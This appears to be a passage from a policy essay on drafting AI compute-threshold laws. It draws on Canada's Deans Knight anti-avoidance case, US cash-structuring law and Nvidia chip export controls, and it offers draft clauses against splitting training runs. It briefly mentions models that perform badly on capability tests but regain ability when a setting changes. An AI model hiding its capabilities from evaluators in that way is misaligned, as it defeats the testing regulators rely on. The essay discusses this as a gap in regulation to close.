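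By the end of 2007, Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug-research company in British Columbia, was running out of cash and had about $90 million of unused tax losses, other deductions and credits. Its finance chief had told the board that these could sell for 4 to 4.5 cents on the dollar. In 2008, under a deal with Matco, a venture capital firm, Forbes moved its assets and debts to a new parent company and kept only the tax losses and credits. Matco paid about $3 million for a debenture, a loan that it could convert into 35 percent of Forbes's voting shares and all its non-voting shares, together 79 percent of the equity. Matco also guaranteed the parent at least $800,000 for the remaining shares. In return, Forbes could not issue shares, pay dividends, sign contracts or start any other business without Matco's consent.

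If every shareholder had signed an agreement of this kind, it would have counted towards control. Matco's managing director therefore bought 100 shares through a holding company that did not sign.

Matco then found an investment firm, Deans Knight Capital Management, that wanted to buy high-yield corporate debt. The firm took over the empty company, renamed it and raised about $100 million from the public in March 2009. Over the next four tax years the company claimed nearly $65 million of the old deductions and credits. Everyone agreed that Matco had never acquired control in the legal sense.

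The three courts each described the purpose of the loss rule differently. The Tax Court thought it was aimed at investors with "effective control", which it found Matco lacked. The Federal Court of Appeal changed this to "actual control" and found that Matco had it. The Supreme Court upheld that result by seven votes to one but rejected both descriptions, because each restated the purpose as another legal test. Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished Parliament's reason for acting from the means it had chosen, which was the share threshold.

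#### How the court found the reason

Justice Rowe started with the text, which let a company keep its losses if either its controlling owners or its business stayed the same. This suggested that Parliament cared about continuity.

Justice Rowe then looked at the surrounding provisions. Canadian law taxes each person on their own income, and the deduction for past losses exists to help a taxpayer who actually suffered those losses and whose income goes up and down. Related provisions adjusted the share threshold in both directions. An investor who acquired an option on shares to avoid the rule was treated as already holding them, while some transfers between related parties did not count as a change of control. He concluded that the threshold was a "rough proxy" for what concerned Parliament.

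The legislative history supported the same conclusion. Parliament's first version of the rule, in 1958, applied when new shareholders acquired more than half the shares. A commentator soon noticed that a buyer could avoid it by acquiring a single share before the end of the company's tax year. Parliament switched to a control test in 1963, and the finance minister told the House of Commons that he wanted to stop people from buying shell companies for their losses.

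The majority concluded from all this that the rule's purpose was to prevent unrelated parties from acquiring a company in order to set its unused losses against income from another business, for the benefit of new shareholders. It then compared the result with that purpose. The company had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only the tax losses and credits linked it to its past. Matco influenced who sat on the board and could veto nearly every decision. In theory the company could refuse the business Matco proposed, but its parent would then lose the $800,000 guarantee, and the company was not allowed to do anything else. The majority therefore found that Matco had the "functional equivalent" of control.

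The majority added that not every deal just short of control is abusive, and that the tax authority must show clear abuse. The 100 shares were useful evidence because their only apparent function was to keep the deal outside the rule. A court could look for similar steps in a training plan.

#### The case for certainty

Justice Côté, dissenting, argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test for the loss rule, based on votes. Since 1988 the tax code had also contained a looser test based on influence, which Parliament had used in many provisions but not in the loss rule. She reasoned that a gap this easy to foresee was probably intentional, and that a taxpayer should not lose the case for using it. She also thought that the "functional equivalent" of control had no known boundaries, and that this uncertainty would discourage people from investing in struggling companies.

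She relied on *Alta Energy* (2021), in which the court had allowed a company to use a tax treaty through Luxembourg. The majority replied that Canada had knowingly accepted that kind of planning to attract investment, but had never accepted trade in tax losses. It added that the looser test would have covered many harmless cases, such as a lender with influence over a troubled borrower, and that Parliament could sensibly choose the clear test for ordinary use and rely on the GAAR for abuse.

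On these facts the majority had the better argument, because Parliament had spent decades closing gaps in the same rule. But the dissent would be harder to answer in an AI case. Compute thresholds are only a few years old, and California's legislature knowingly left models below its threshold for possible future legislation.

A drafter can avoid the problem by writing the reason for the rule into the statute. A stated purpose "to ensure that independent evaluators test any system as capable as the most advanced models before its release" gives a court something to compare with the result. A stated purpose "to regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations" would not help, because it only repeats the means.

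### How well GAARs perform

The Supreme Court of Canada decided six GAAR appeals from 1988 through *Deans Knight*. The government won four and lost two. Six unusually difficult cases are weak evidence of how the rule works in routine audits. Mondaq reports that the government has since won another case about traded losses, *Total Energy Services*, in the Federal Court of Appeal in April 2025. In Britain, the advisory panel's first opinion, published in 2017, went against a scheme that rewarded employees in gold bullion, and most of its later opinions also favoured the tax authority.

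Court victories do not measure deterrence, because deterred schemes never reach court. Measuring deterrence would require comparing similar companies with and without a GAAR, but governments often introduce one alongside other reforms, as Canada did, which makes the effects hard to separate. *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, a 2022 Government of Canada consultation paper, calls the rule "reasonably effective", but the same government ran the rule, and the paper also proposes strengthening it.

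*Deans Knight* suggests that the rule did not fully deter avoidance. The parties acted twenty years after Canada adopted it, and the share prospectus warned investors that the tax authority might challenge the losses. The parent company received about $3.8 million for deductions that later saved many times as much in tax. The risk of a challenge may have lowered the price, but the company was also desperate to sell.

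Simple arithmetic helps explain why people take the risk. Suppose a scheme saves tax of T, and the authority has a probability p of discovering it and winning. Without a penalty, a taxpayer who loses pays only the tax it would have owed anyway, plus interest and legal fees. If there is a penalty at a rate k, the expected gain, leaving out interest and fees, is:

(1 − p) × T − p × k × T

The gain is positive whenever p is less than 1 / (1 + k). With Canada's 25 percent penalty, the scheme is profitable if the authority's chance of success is below 80 percent. With Britain's 60 percent penalty, the threshold is 62.5 percent. Taxpayers also worry about their reputations and dislike risk, so the penalties probably deter more than this calculation implies. Taxpayers can avoid Canada's penalty by disclosing the transaction, so the penalty also encourages disclosure, which makes discovery much more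 likely.

### Two developers just below a limit

Suppose an AI statute requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and states the purpose suggested above. A short GAAR for it could read:

> (1) This section applies to an arrangement if (a) it keeps a model, or several models that work together, outside a duty or limit in this Act; (b) this was one of its main purposes; and (c) its result defeats the purpose of this Act.
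>
> (2) This section does not apply to the use of a method that achieves the same capability with less total computation, counting the training of any earlier model it draws on, whatever the developer's reasons.
>
> (3) The regulator may apply the duty or limit as if the developer had done the work as it would have without that purpose.

Two developers each plan a single run of 1.9 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $190 million. One of them, the splitting developer, decides to train two models instead, each using 9.5 × 10^25 operations. One model specialises in mathematics and programming, the other handles everything else, and a small program sends each request to the right model. The models share no weights, so they are counted separately under a rule that traces weights. Splitting the run raises the cost to $205 million, and a planning memo gives the licence as the reason for the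 split.

The efficient developer finds a training method that halves the computation. It trains one model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations for $95 million. Evaluators later find that both developers' systems have the same dangerous capabilities.

| Step | Splitting developer | Efficient developer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Needs no licence | Needs no licence |
| Purpose | To avoid the licence; without the limit it would have trained one model | To save $95 million; it would have used the method without the limit |
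| Abuse | An untested system as capable as the most advanced models | The same |
| Outcome | The regulator treats the two models as one, trained with 1.9 × 10^26 operations | No action under the GAAR |

Both developers' results defeat the purpose of the Act, so only the purpose step distinguishes them. Tax courts can rely more on the abuse step because most honest transactions produce results that the legislature accepts, whereas honest AI research can produce the result that the legislature feared.

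Subsection (2) is necessary because motives are often mixed. If the limit had been part of the efficient developer's reason for seeking a method that used less computation, the "one of the main purposes" test alone would treat it like the splitting developer, even though it had made a real technical advance. Omitting the subsection would encourage developers to hide their reasons for useful research. The words "in total" keep the exception from covering a developer that merely relies on earlier computation, such as by training on the outputs of a much larger model. That developer would still have to pass the purpose test.

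The memo makes this example easy. Without it, the regulator would have to rely on the extra $15 million that the split cost.

### Whether a ban should depend on purpose

The efficient developer's innocent motives would not help someone harmed by its model. A law that bans systems with a certain capability should apply to both developers.

Tax law has good reasons to consider purpose. Legislatures offer taxpayers many choices, such as whether to rent or buy, and most of these affect how much tax they owe. If officials could reopen any transaction that was taxed less than some alternative, nobody could plan. By contrast, the harm from a dangerous AI system doesn't depend on what the developer intended.

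The statute can therefore separate coverage from punishment. A regulator could designate any system that reaches the prohibited capability, regardless of the developer's motive, and order the developer to stop using it or apply for a licence. The GAAR would determine who also pays a penalty and whose duties apply from the date of the original arrangement. The efficient developer would have to submit its model for testing once the regulator notified it, but would have no duties or penalty for the period before. The splitting developer would owe a penalty for having trained its models without a licence.

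Designation without a purpose test may prevent a developer that has followed every rule from releasing a model it has paid for. It also requires reliable tests of capability. For a duty to publish a report, where the danger is smaller, a legislature could reasonably leave the efficient developer alone until it next revises the threshold.

### When the decision comes too late

Deans Knight claimed its deductions for 2009 to 2012, and the Supreme Court did not rule until May 2023. Despite the delay, the public accounts ended up roughly where they would have been without the scheme. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) announced after the judgment that it had prepaid about $21.6 million in 2014 to limit interest and penalties, and that it would forfeit the money.

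A regulator that wins an AI case eleven years late cannot restore the earlier position. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people have copies. If it has kept the weights and sold access, the regulator can still order it to withdraw the model, but customers may already have used it for purposes the legislature wanted to prevent, or trained their own models on its outputs. Even a one-year delay may outlast the model's commercial life.

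This also changes how large a fine must be to deter. A taxpayer who loses in court gives back the benefit, whereas a developer who loses keeps the head start it gained by skipping the licence. If the head start is worth V and the regulator has a probability p of winning, a fine deters only if it is larger than V / p. If the head start is worth $50 million and the regulator has a 25 percent chance of winning, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. A penalty of 25 or 60 percent of the benefit, as in the tax rules, would be far too small. No fine would deter a developer that expects to go bankrupt if a competitor releases first.

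A GAAR therefore suits duties that are still worth performing late, such as reporting incidents or testing a model that remains in service. For a ban on training or release, the regulator also needs ways to act beforehand, such as advance rulings and stop orders. Mandatory disclosure would help with both. The rules could require developers to report any plan in which several models together use more compute than the limit allows, with a much higher penalty if they fail to report it.

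### Certainty for honest developers

A company that has counted its compute correctly wants to be able to rely on the number. After *Deans Knight*, as Ding complains, the share threshold gives taxpayers less assurance and the court has more discretion. Ding suggests that Deans Knight might have won if Matco had taken less control, but nobody can say how much less.

The majority argued that a GAAR affects few people, because it applies only to planned avoidance, which usually involves expert advisers who can judge the risk. It cited the warning in the share prospectus as an example. Justice Côté replied that companies commonly include such warnings whether or not they are avoiding tax. The majority's general point would apply well to large AI developers, which also have expert lawyers, but less so to a small company that modifies someone else's model. A drafter could limit the GAAR to developers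 above a certain size, or to projects that use at least a tenth of the threshold.

Another answer is an expert panel. An AI version of the British panel could combine engineers with lawyers, so that people who know how developers normally train models would judge whether a step was contrived. It would have to give its opinion within weeks. Publishing the opinions would gradually show developers where the boundary lies, but publication is harder than in tax. With so few frontier developers, readers could often identify the company, and a detailed opinion could reveal trade secrets or teach others how to get around the limit. The panel could publish its reasoning in general terms and give the full opinion only to the developer and the regulator.

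Canada's penalty also has an exception that AI law could copy. A taxpayer owes no penalty if it reasonably relied on official guidance or a court decision about an identical or almost identical transaction. At first there would be no such decisions about AI, so the regulator would have to publish worked examples before the GAAR took effect. It could begin with the two developers above and add cases in which a developer trains separate models for separate products or stops a run early because the model is good enough.

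## Making deliberate splitting an offence

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a regulator treat a split project as a single project and impose the duty the developer avoided. A legislature can also make the splitting itself a crime. The United States did this in 1986 for people who break up cash transactions to keep banks from reporting them. That offence is the closest existing model for a law against dividing a training run to stay below a threshold, and its history shows how easily enforcers can misuse it.

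### Cash reports and structuring

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires American banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, so that investigators can trace criminal money. That was still the threshold in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, although the Treasury was working on an increase. Some money-services businesses in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico must report from $1,000 under an order that runs to 1 March 2027, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). Banks and other institutions filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a lawmakers' letter that Orrick (2026) summarises. The letter also cites a finding that law enforcement accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports.

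An aggregation rule covers the simplest way of splitting. The federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR) requires a bank to add up all the cash transactions that it knows one person made, or had others make, at any of its branches in a single business day. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the rule, gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and $6,000 in his employer's later that day. The bank must treat the two deposits as a total of $11,000.

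A customer can get around the daily total by coming back the next day or by using several banks. Section 5324 of title 31 makes this an offence if the customer does it to prevent a report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for bank examiners, quotes the official definition of structuring, which covers cash "in any amount", at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. Each deposit may be legal and the money honestly earned, because the offence depends on the purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday commits no crime if those were her takings, but she does if she had all $19,800 on Monday and held half back to keep the bank from reporting it. Under the manual, examiners should not assume structuring from two such deposits.

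Without section 5324, deliberately splitting transactions to keep them from being reported would be avoidance, since the customer would break no rule. The section makes the splitting itself an offence. The penalty is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The maximum prison term rises to ten years if the person also breaks another law or acts as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. The section also covers attempts and people who help.

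A US regulation on carrying cash across the border makes intent to evade part of its counting rule. The traveller must report more than $10,000 carried "at one time", which the eCFR defines as one calendar day, or "one or more days" if the purpose is to evade the report. An AI law with a time window could, for example, add up modifications to a model over 12 months in ordinary cases, and over any period if the developer spaced them out to stay under the threshold.

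### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in Reno, Nevada, and the casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but not payments by cashier's check, which a bank issues and guarantees. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought checks for less than $10,000, each from a different bank. According to the dissenting opinion, he and his wife tried to buy two checks at some banks and cancelled when told the bank would have to file a report.

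Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the transactions to prevent reports but argued that he had not known this was a crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. The statute's penalty clause applied only to a person "willfully violating" it. Because section 5324 already required a purpose to evade, the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to add a further requirement, and held that the government must prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts that had considered the question had held otherwise.

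Justice Ginsburg, for the majority, also argued that splitting is not obviously wrong. A business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. She cited an 1873 case in which the Court approved of a man who owed $20 and paid with two $10 checks to avoid a two-cent stamp duty on checks of $20 or more.

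Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that ignorance of the law is generally no defence. He argued that anyone who splits cash to prevent a report must already know that the government regulates such transactions, so the charge would hardly surprise them. He thought the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority answered that a jury can infer knowledge of the law from the defendant's conduct.

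The dissent was right that the purpose requirement already protected people who split their cash for unrelated reasons. But the majority was interpreting the word "willfully", which Congress had used and could change. That September, eight months after the ruling, Congress gave section 5324 its own penalty clause without that word.

### What prosecutors must prove now

The government now has to prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. It does not have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sets out these elements.

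Few people write down why they split a deposit, so prosecutors usually infer the purpose from the pattern. Ratzlaf's cancelled purchases are good evidence because little besides a wish to avoid reports explains them. A run of deposits just under $10,000 is weaker evidence, since a business may take in about that much. Investigators can compare the deposits with the customer's earlier habits and the cash the business had on hand.

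Even a suspicious pattern can have an innocent explanation. In a case the majority cited, a man was given cash by an old woman who hid hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house, and he deposited it in amounts under $10,000. He said he was protecting her privacy and feared burglars. An appeals court held that a jury could believe him.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government can also take structured money through civil forfeiture, without charging the owner with a crime. It needs probable cause to seize the money. To keep the money, it must show that structuring more likely than not took place. According to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS seized assets worth $193.1 million in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, in 736 investigations based mainly on structuring.

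The inspector general's staff examined a random sample of 301 cases, according to passages quoted in Hot Air's *IRS seized millions from legal businesses because of how they made deposits* (2017). They could not determine the source of the money in 23. Of the other 278, they linked 26 to an illegal source or other illegal activity and found no evidence of either in 252, or 91 percent. Techdirt's *Investigation Finds IRS Seized Millions Of Dollars From Innocent Individuals* reports that 210 of the 252 cases involved cash businesses, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. In 231 cases the staff found no tax violation either, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017). The government kept $17.1 million from those 231.

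Structuring is an offence even when the money is lawful, and some of the owners in the 91 percent figure had probably meant to avoid the reports. But the IRS often had little basis for deciding which ones. Its agents relied mainly on deposit patterns to justify seizures and usually interviewed the owner only afterwards. In 54 investigations the owner gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered it. In 37 investigations, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute in order to settle the forfeiture.

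In October 2014, the same month as a critical *New York Times* article, the IRS said it would no longer pursue forfeiture of lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances and with a senior official's approval. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in 2014 to 22 in 2015. The RESPECT Act, a bipartisan bill to put limits into law, returned to Congress within days of the inspector general's report, according to Money Laundering News (2017).

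Congress enacted the limits in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal another crime. An owner who asks promptly can also get a court hearing within 30 days. The Act left the offence unchanged, so a person can still go to prison for structuring legally earned money.

For AI, the main danger is letting a regulator act on a pattern before asking the developer to explain it. A regulator that could freeze a developer's chips because two runs stopped just below a limit would repeat the IRS's mistake, with much greater harm to the developer. It should normally have to ask for an explanation first. But if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, the regulator could order a halt of a few days, with a court hearing before the order expires.

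### A splitting offence for AI

An AI law could forbid dividing training, ownership or records in terms like these:

> (1) No person may do any of the following so that a limit or reporting duty in this Act will not apply: (a) divide the training of a model, or of several models that will work together, between runs, sites, companies or periods; (b) divide or transfer ownership or control of a developer, a model or computing equipment; (c) divide, withhold or alter records of computation.
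>
> (2) A person commits an offence under subsection (1) only if (a) the limit or duty would have applied to the undivided activity, (b) the person knew of the limit or duty, and (c) the person would not have made the division without it.
>
> (3) A person who attempts such a division, or knowingly helps with one, commits the same offence.
>
> (4) The size or timing of training runs is not enough on its own to prove purpose.
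>
> (5) A person who describes a planned division to the regulator in full, at least 30 days before starting it, commits no offence under this section.

Subsection (2) is narrower than the anti-avoidance rule in the previous section, which applies if escaping the limit was one of the main purposes. The test is stricter because the penalty is criminal. Suppose a developer would have used two sites anyway, because neither had enough power on its own, and its managers were also pleased to stay below the limit. The regulator might still treat the work as one project under the anti-avoidance rule, but nobody would have committed an offence. The efficient developer in the previous section would not commit the offence either, because it did not split anything.

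Subsection (5) distinguishes open avoidance from concealed avoidance. Once the regulator knows about a plan, it can apply the aggregation or anti-avoidance rules in time and has little need to prosecute.

The offence adds least where the aggregation rule is already complete. If the law traces weights from one company to the next, splitting a run between companies does not reduce the total that counts, and a developer that hides the total has already broken the main rule. The offence matters more when a developer spreads its work over many cloud companies to stay below each one's reporting threshold, so that nobody can see all of it. That developer is in almost the same position as Ratzlaf, because it has prevented a report that someone else had a duty to make.

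The penalty for deliberate splitting should depend on which requirement it was meant to avoid. Splitting to avoid a licence requirement or a ban could carry prison for the managers responsible, which may deter them even when a fine on the company would not. A fine is enough for splitting to avoid a transparency report.

### Three mental standards on the same facts

Suppose an AI law requires a developer to report any model it trains with more than 10^26 operations, and counts each company's computation separately. A developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its head of training knows about the reporting duty. She runs 8 × 10^25 operations in the company's own data centre and pays an unrelated contractor to finish the run with the other 4 × 10^25. She writes to a colleague that this way neither company will have to report. She has never heard of the splitting offence and believes the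 plan is legal.

The facts in the last column of the table are the same, except that she hires the contractor only because her company has run out of chips, and she never considers the report.

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove besides the split | Split to avoid the report | Split for lack of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the law | She meant to avoid the report and knew that splitting for this purpose was illegal | Not guilty | Not guilty |
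| Purpose to evade | She knew of the reporting duty and split the run to avoid it | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Strict liability | Nothing | Guilty | Guilty |

If prosecutors had to prove that a company knew splitting was illegal, companies could protect themselves with legal opinions. The majority in *Ratzlaf* noted that relying on a lawyer's advice in good faith could negate the intent needed for related reporting offences. A developer could find a lawyer who thought the split was legal and get a written opinion saying so. If the prosecutor has to prove only a purpose to evade, that opinion doesn't help the developer, and may show that it knew about the duty.

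Strict liability in this example is effectively an aggregation rule with a criminal penalty. It is too harsh a standard for a crime because it would punish a developer that split its work because of an ordinary chip shortage. The duty to file the missing report can still apply whatever the developer's reasons for splitting.

### Evidence from inside the company

Patterns are weaker evidence of evasion in AI training than in cash deposits. Banks can compare a strange deposit with millions of ordinary ones, while developers carry out few very large training runs and keep changing how they do them. Developers also routinely split their work. They spread it over several sites because no single site has enough power or chips, stop and restart runs when equipment fails, train in stages with different teams, and pay contractors to produce data. A total just below the limit may only reflect the budget.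 Subsection (4) therefore requires more than the pattern.

Large developers leave better written evidence than gamblers. A run near the limit is so expensive that many people have to approve it, and they exchange budgets, chip schedules and board papers. The most useful record is an earlier plan for a single run, especially if the developer abandoned it soon after being told of the limit. A developer that drops a cloud company on learning that it will report the work acts much as Ratzlaf did when he cancelled his purchases. Because there are so few large developers, an investigator can also learn how each normally works. Finding split workloads in the first place is a technical problem for inspectors.

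Lawyers' advice may be the best evidence of deliberate splitting, but American law generally keeps it confidential unless the client uses it to commit a crime. Making deliberate splitting an offence could therefore give investigators access to some planning documents that would otherwise stay confidential.

A company's purpose is harder to establish than one person's. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a case about missing cash reports, an appeals court let the jury combine what different employees knew, but purposes are harder to combine. If an engineer splits a run for technical reasons and a lawyer elsewhere in the company knows that the split will avoid a report, nobody has split the run for that purpose. The statute could require the purpose to belong to someone with authority to approve the split, or to someone who persuaded that person to approve it.

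A criminal trial, like a tax case, comes too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading. But the offence covers attempts, so investigators can act once a developer has taken real steps towards splitting a training run, before the combined run passes the limit.

### Fair notice

Due process under the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to set standards clear enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A court can strike down a law as void for vagueness if it fails either requirement. If a law is ambiguous but not void, the court should prefer the reading that favours the defendant under the rule of lenity, as the majority in *Ratzlaf* said it would have done had the text been unclear. The majority cited *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court held that a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles did not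 cover an aeroplane. A court could likewise refuse to apply an AI offence about "training runs" to a new method that engineers do not call training.

A limit of 10^26 operations gives developers very clear notice of what the rule covers, but a ban on dividing the work gives less, because it is uncertain where one project ends and another begins. For example, a developer that resumes training last year's model may be continuing an old project or starting a new one.

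A purpose requirement helps because it excludes people who cross an unclear boundary by accident. In *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), a trucking company had sent an explosive liquid through a tunnel into New York, despite a regulation that required drivers to avoid tunnels "so far as practicable". The Supreme Court upheld the regulation, partly because the government had to prove that the company knew of a safer practicable route or had deliberately failed to look for one. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court said that a mental element can reduce a law's vagueness, especially where the concern is whether people had fair notice of what it prohibits. A developer that divides a training run to escape a limit already knows about the limit.

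A purpose requirement answers only part of a vagueness challenge. The prosecutor must still show that the developer divided something, and proof of a bad motive does not define what counts as one run or one model. A purpose requirement also does not prevent arbitrary enforcement, since Section 5324 had one throughout the years when IRS agents seized money before asking about purpose.

Describing the purpose as "evading" a duty can suggest that the conduct was already illegal, which invites an argument over whether a person can evade a duty that never arose. The draft clause avoids this by applying when a person divided the work "so that a limit or reporting duty in this Act will not apply". The regulator can clarify the rest of the clause with published examples and advance rulings. In *Flipside*, the Court applied a less strict vagueness test to business regulation partly because companies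 can consult the law in advance and may be able to ask for clarification.

Telling people about the rule directly is also much easier in AI than in banking. The Treasury proposed in 1988 that banks tell cash customers about the ban on structuring, but withdrew the proposal the next year. An AI regulator could write to every developer and cloud company near the limit and require a senior manager to confirm each year that the company's planning staff have read the rule.

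## Borrowing from export controls

American export law has an offence of acting with intent to evade, which is broader than the structuring offence, and three other tools. It applies all four to the chips used to train AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules. They are a useful precedent for AI limits because they depend on exact numbers and because Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, almost immediately redesigned a product to fall outside them.

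### Four tools

The control entry for AI chips, 3A090, appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The evasion clause is in the bureau's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) quotes the newest end-use control, which took effect in November 2026.

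| Tool | Wording | What decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical parameter | "A 'total processing performance' of 4800 or more" (3A090) | The measured properties of the chip |
| Design-intent term | "designed or marketed for use in datacenters" (3A090, Note 2) | The purpose for which the maker built or sold it |
| End-use or end-user control | "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'" (§ 744.24) | Who will use the chip and how, and what the seller knows about it |
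| Evasion clause | "any other action with intent to evade" export law (§ 764.2(h)) | The person's intent |

An exporter can check a technical parameter against a datasheet, but a manufacturer can design around it. The other tools are harder to design around and require more evidence.

### Nvidia's A800 and performance density

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip to China. A general rule followed in October, covering only chips with both a processing performance of at least 4,800 and a data-transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The transfer rate matters because the thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange results.

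The A100 met both conditions, the second one exactly. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but fell outside the rule because its transfer rate was 400 gigabytes per second.

Total processing performance, or TPP, combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

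The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The European Commission's count of training compute does not weight operations by bit length.

In October 2023 the bureau replaced the transfer rate with performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 mm², so its density is about 6.0. Only silicon with advanced transistors counts towards the area, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon of an older type.

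The top tier of the rule now covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Removing the transfer-rate test was enough to cover the A800. The density test addresses a different workaround, replacing one large chip with several small ones.

| Chip | TPP | Density | In the top tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 or A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes, on TPP alone |
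| Half an A100 (413 mm²) | 2,496 | 6.0 | Yes, because of its density |
| A quarter of an A100 (about 207 mm²) | 1,248 | 6.0 | No |

Cutting a chip in half halves its TPP but leaves its density the same. If the rule tested only TPP, a buyer could get the A100's processing power from two uncontrolled chips. The density test raises that number to at least four, because the pieces avoid the test only if their TPP is below 1,600. Connecting more chips also costs more and wastes more time on communication.

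A manufacturer could instead spread the same circuits over a larger area, but a lower tier of the rule makes this expensive. That tier covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. To escape both tiers, the half-size chip would need more than 1,560 mm² of silicon, almost four times its original area. In 2023 the bureau let exporters sell many lower-tier chips if they notified it 25 days beforehand, which gave it a chance to object. Mondaq calls this a "gray zone" for chips that pass the density test but go against the rule's original intention.

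Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just outside both parts of the lower tier. It was much weaker for training than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but its faster memory made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too, although it later let sales resume. A limit on training compute has the same weakness if developers can get the capability they want from inference instead.

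A rule that applies only when two conditions are met lets a company escape it by avoiding whichever condition is easier to avoid. Nvidia could escape the export controls by reducing its chips' transfer rate, without giving up any processing power. California's heavier duties apply only to developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a developer can escape them by staying below either one.

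Second, a threshold based on a total works better alongside a measure that does not fall when someone splits the work. An AI law could cover any model above 10^26 operations, and any model above 3 × 10^25 operations that also scores above a set level on a capability test. The ratio between those figures is roughly the same as between 4,800 and 1,600. A developer that divided one project into two models would halve the compute behind each, but might not lower their scores much. The score requirement would be only as reliable as the test.

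### Why the A800 was lawful

Nvidia designed the A800 to fit the rule and said so openly, but the evasion clause gave the government little basis for a case. The clause forbids acting with intent to evade a provision of export law, a licence or an order, and no provision prohibited selling a chip with a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second.

A prosecutor could reply that this reading makes the clause redundant, since the regulations already prohibit violations, attempts and conspiracies. The same ban appears separately in the statute, at 50 U.S.C. § 4819, and courts try to give every provision some effect. But the clause would not be redundant if it covered only deceptive steps towards an export that needs a licence, such as forming a front company or relabelling a box. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so a court would probably prefer that narrower reading to one that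 made it a crime to design a product with a legal limit in mind.

The A800 also met part of the government's aim, because a cluster of A800s exchanges data more slowly than a cluster of A100s, and transfer rate was one of the two properties the government restricted. The Commerce Department still changed the rule in response to the chip. Gina Raimondo, then its secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and the chip still enabled AI work, she would control it the next day.

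An AI statute with only a compute limit and a ban on evasion would therefore let a developer train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations. If the legislature wants to cover some models below the limit, it needs a counting rule, a designation power or a general anti-avoidance rule. The legislature should also let the regulator change the limit quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defended the bureau's short notice in 2022 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. Developers could similarly rush to finish a training run before a new limit took effect.

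The 2022 rule had one useful safeguard. It covered chips that had the prohibited transfer rate or were "programmable to have" it, so Nvidia could not sell a full-speed chip with a software limit that customers could remove. AI law needs the same safeguard for models that perform badly on a test but regain their ability when a user changes a setting.

### What proved intent in smuggling cases

The evasion clause and related offences work better against people who hide where controlled chips are going. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* (2025) reports that in November 2025 prosecutors announced charges against four people over shipments of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors allege that the group sent about 400 A100s and that investigators stopped two further shipments, one of H100s and one of 50 H200s, a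 newer chip.

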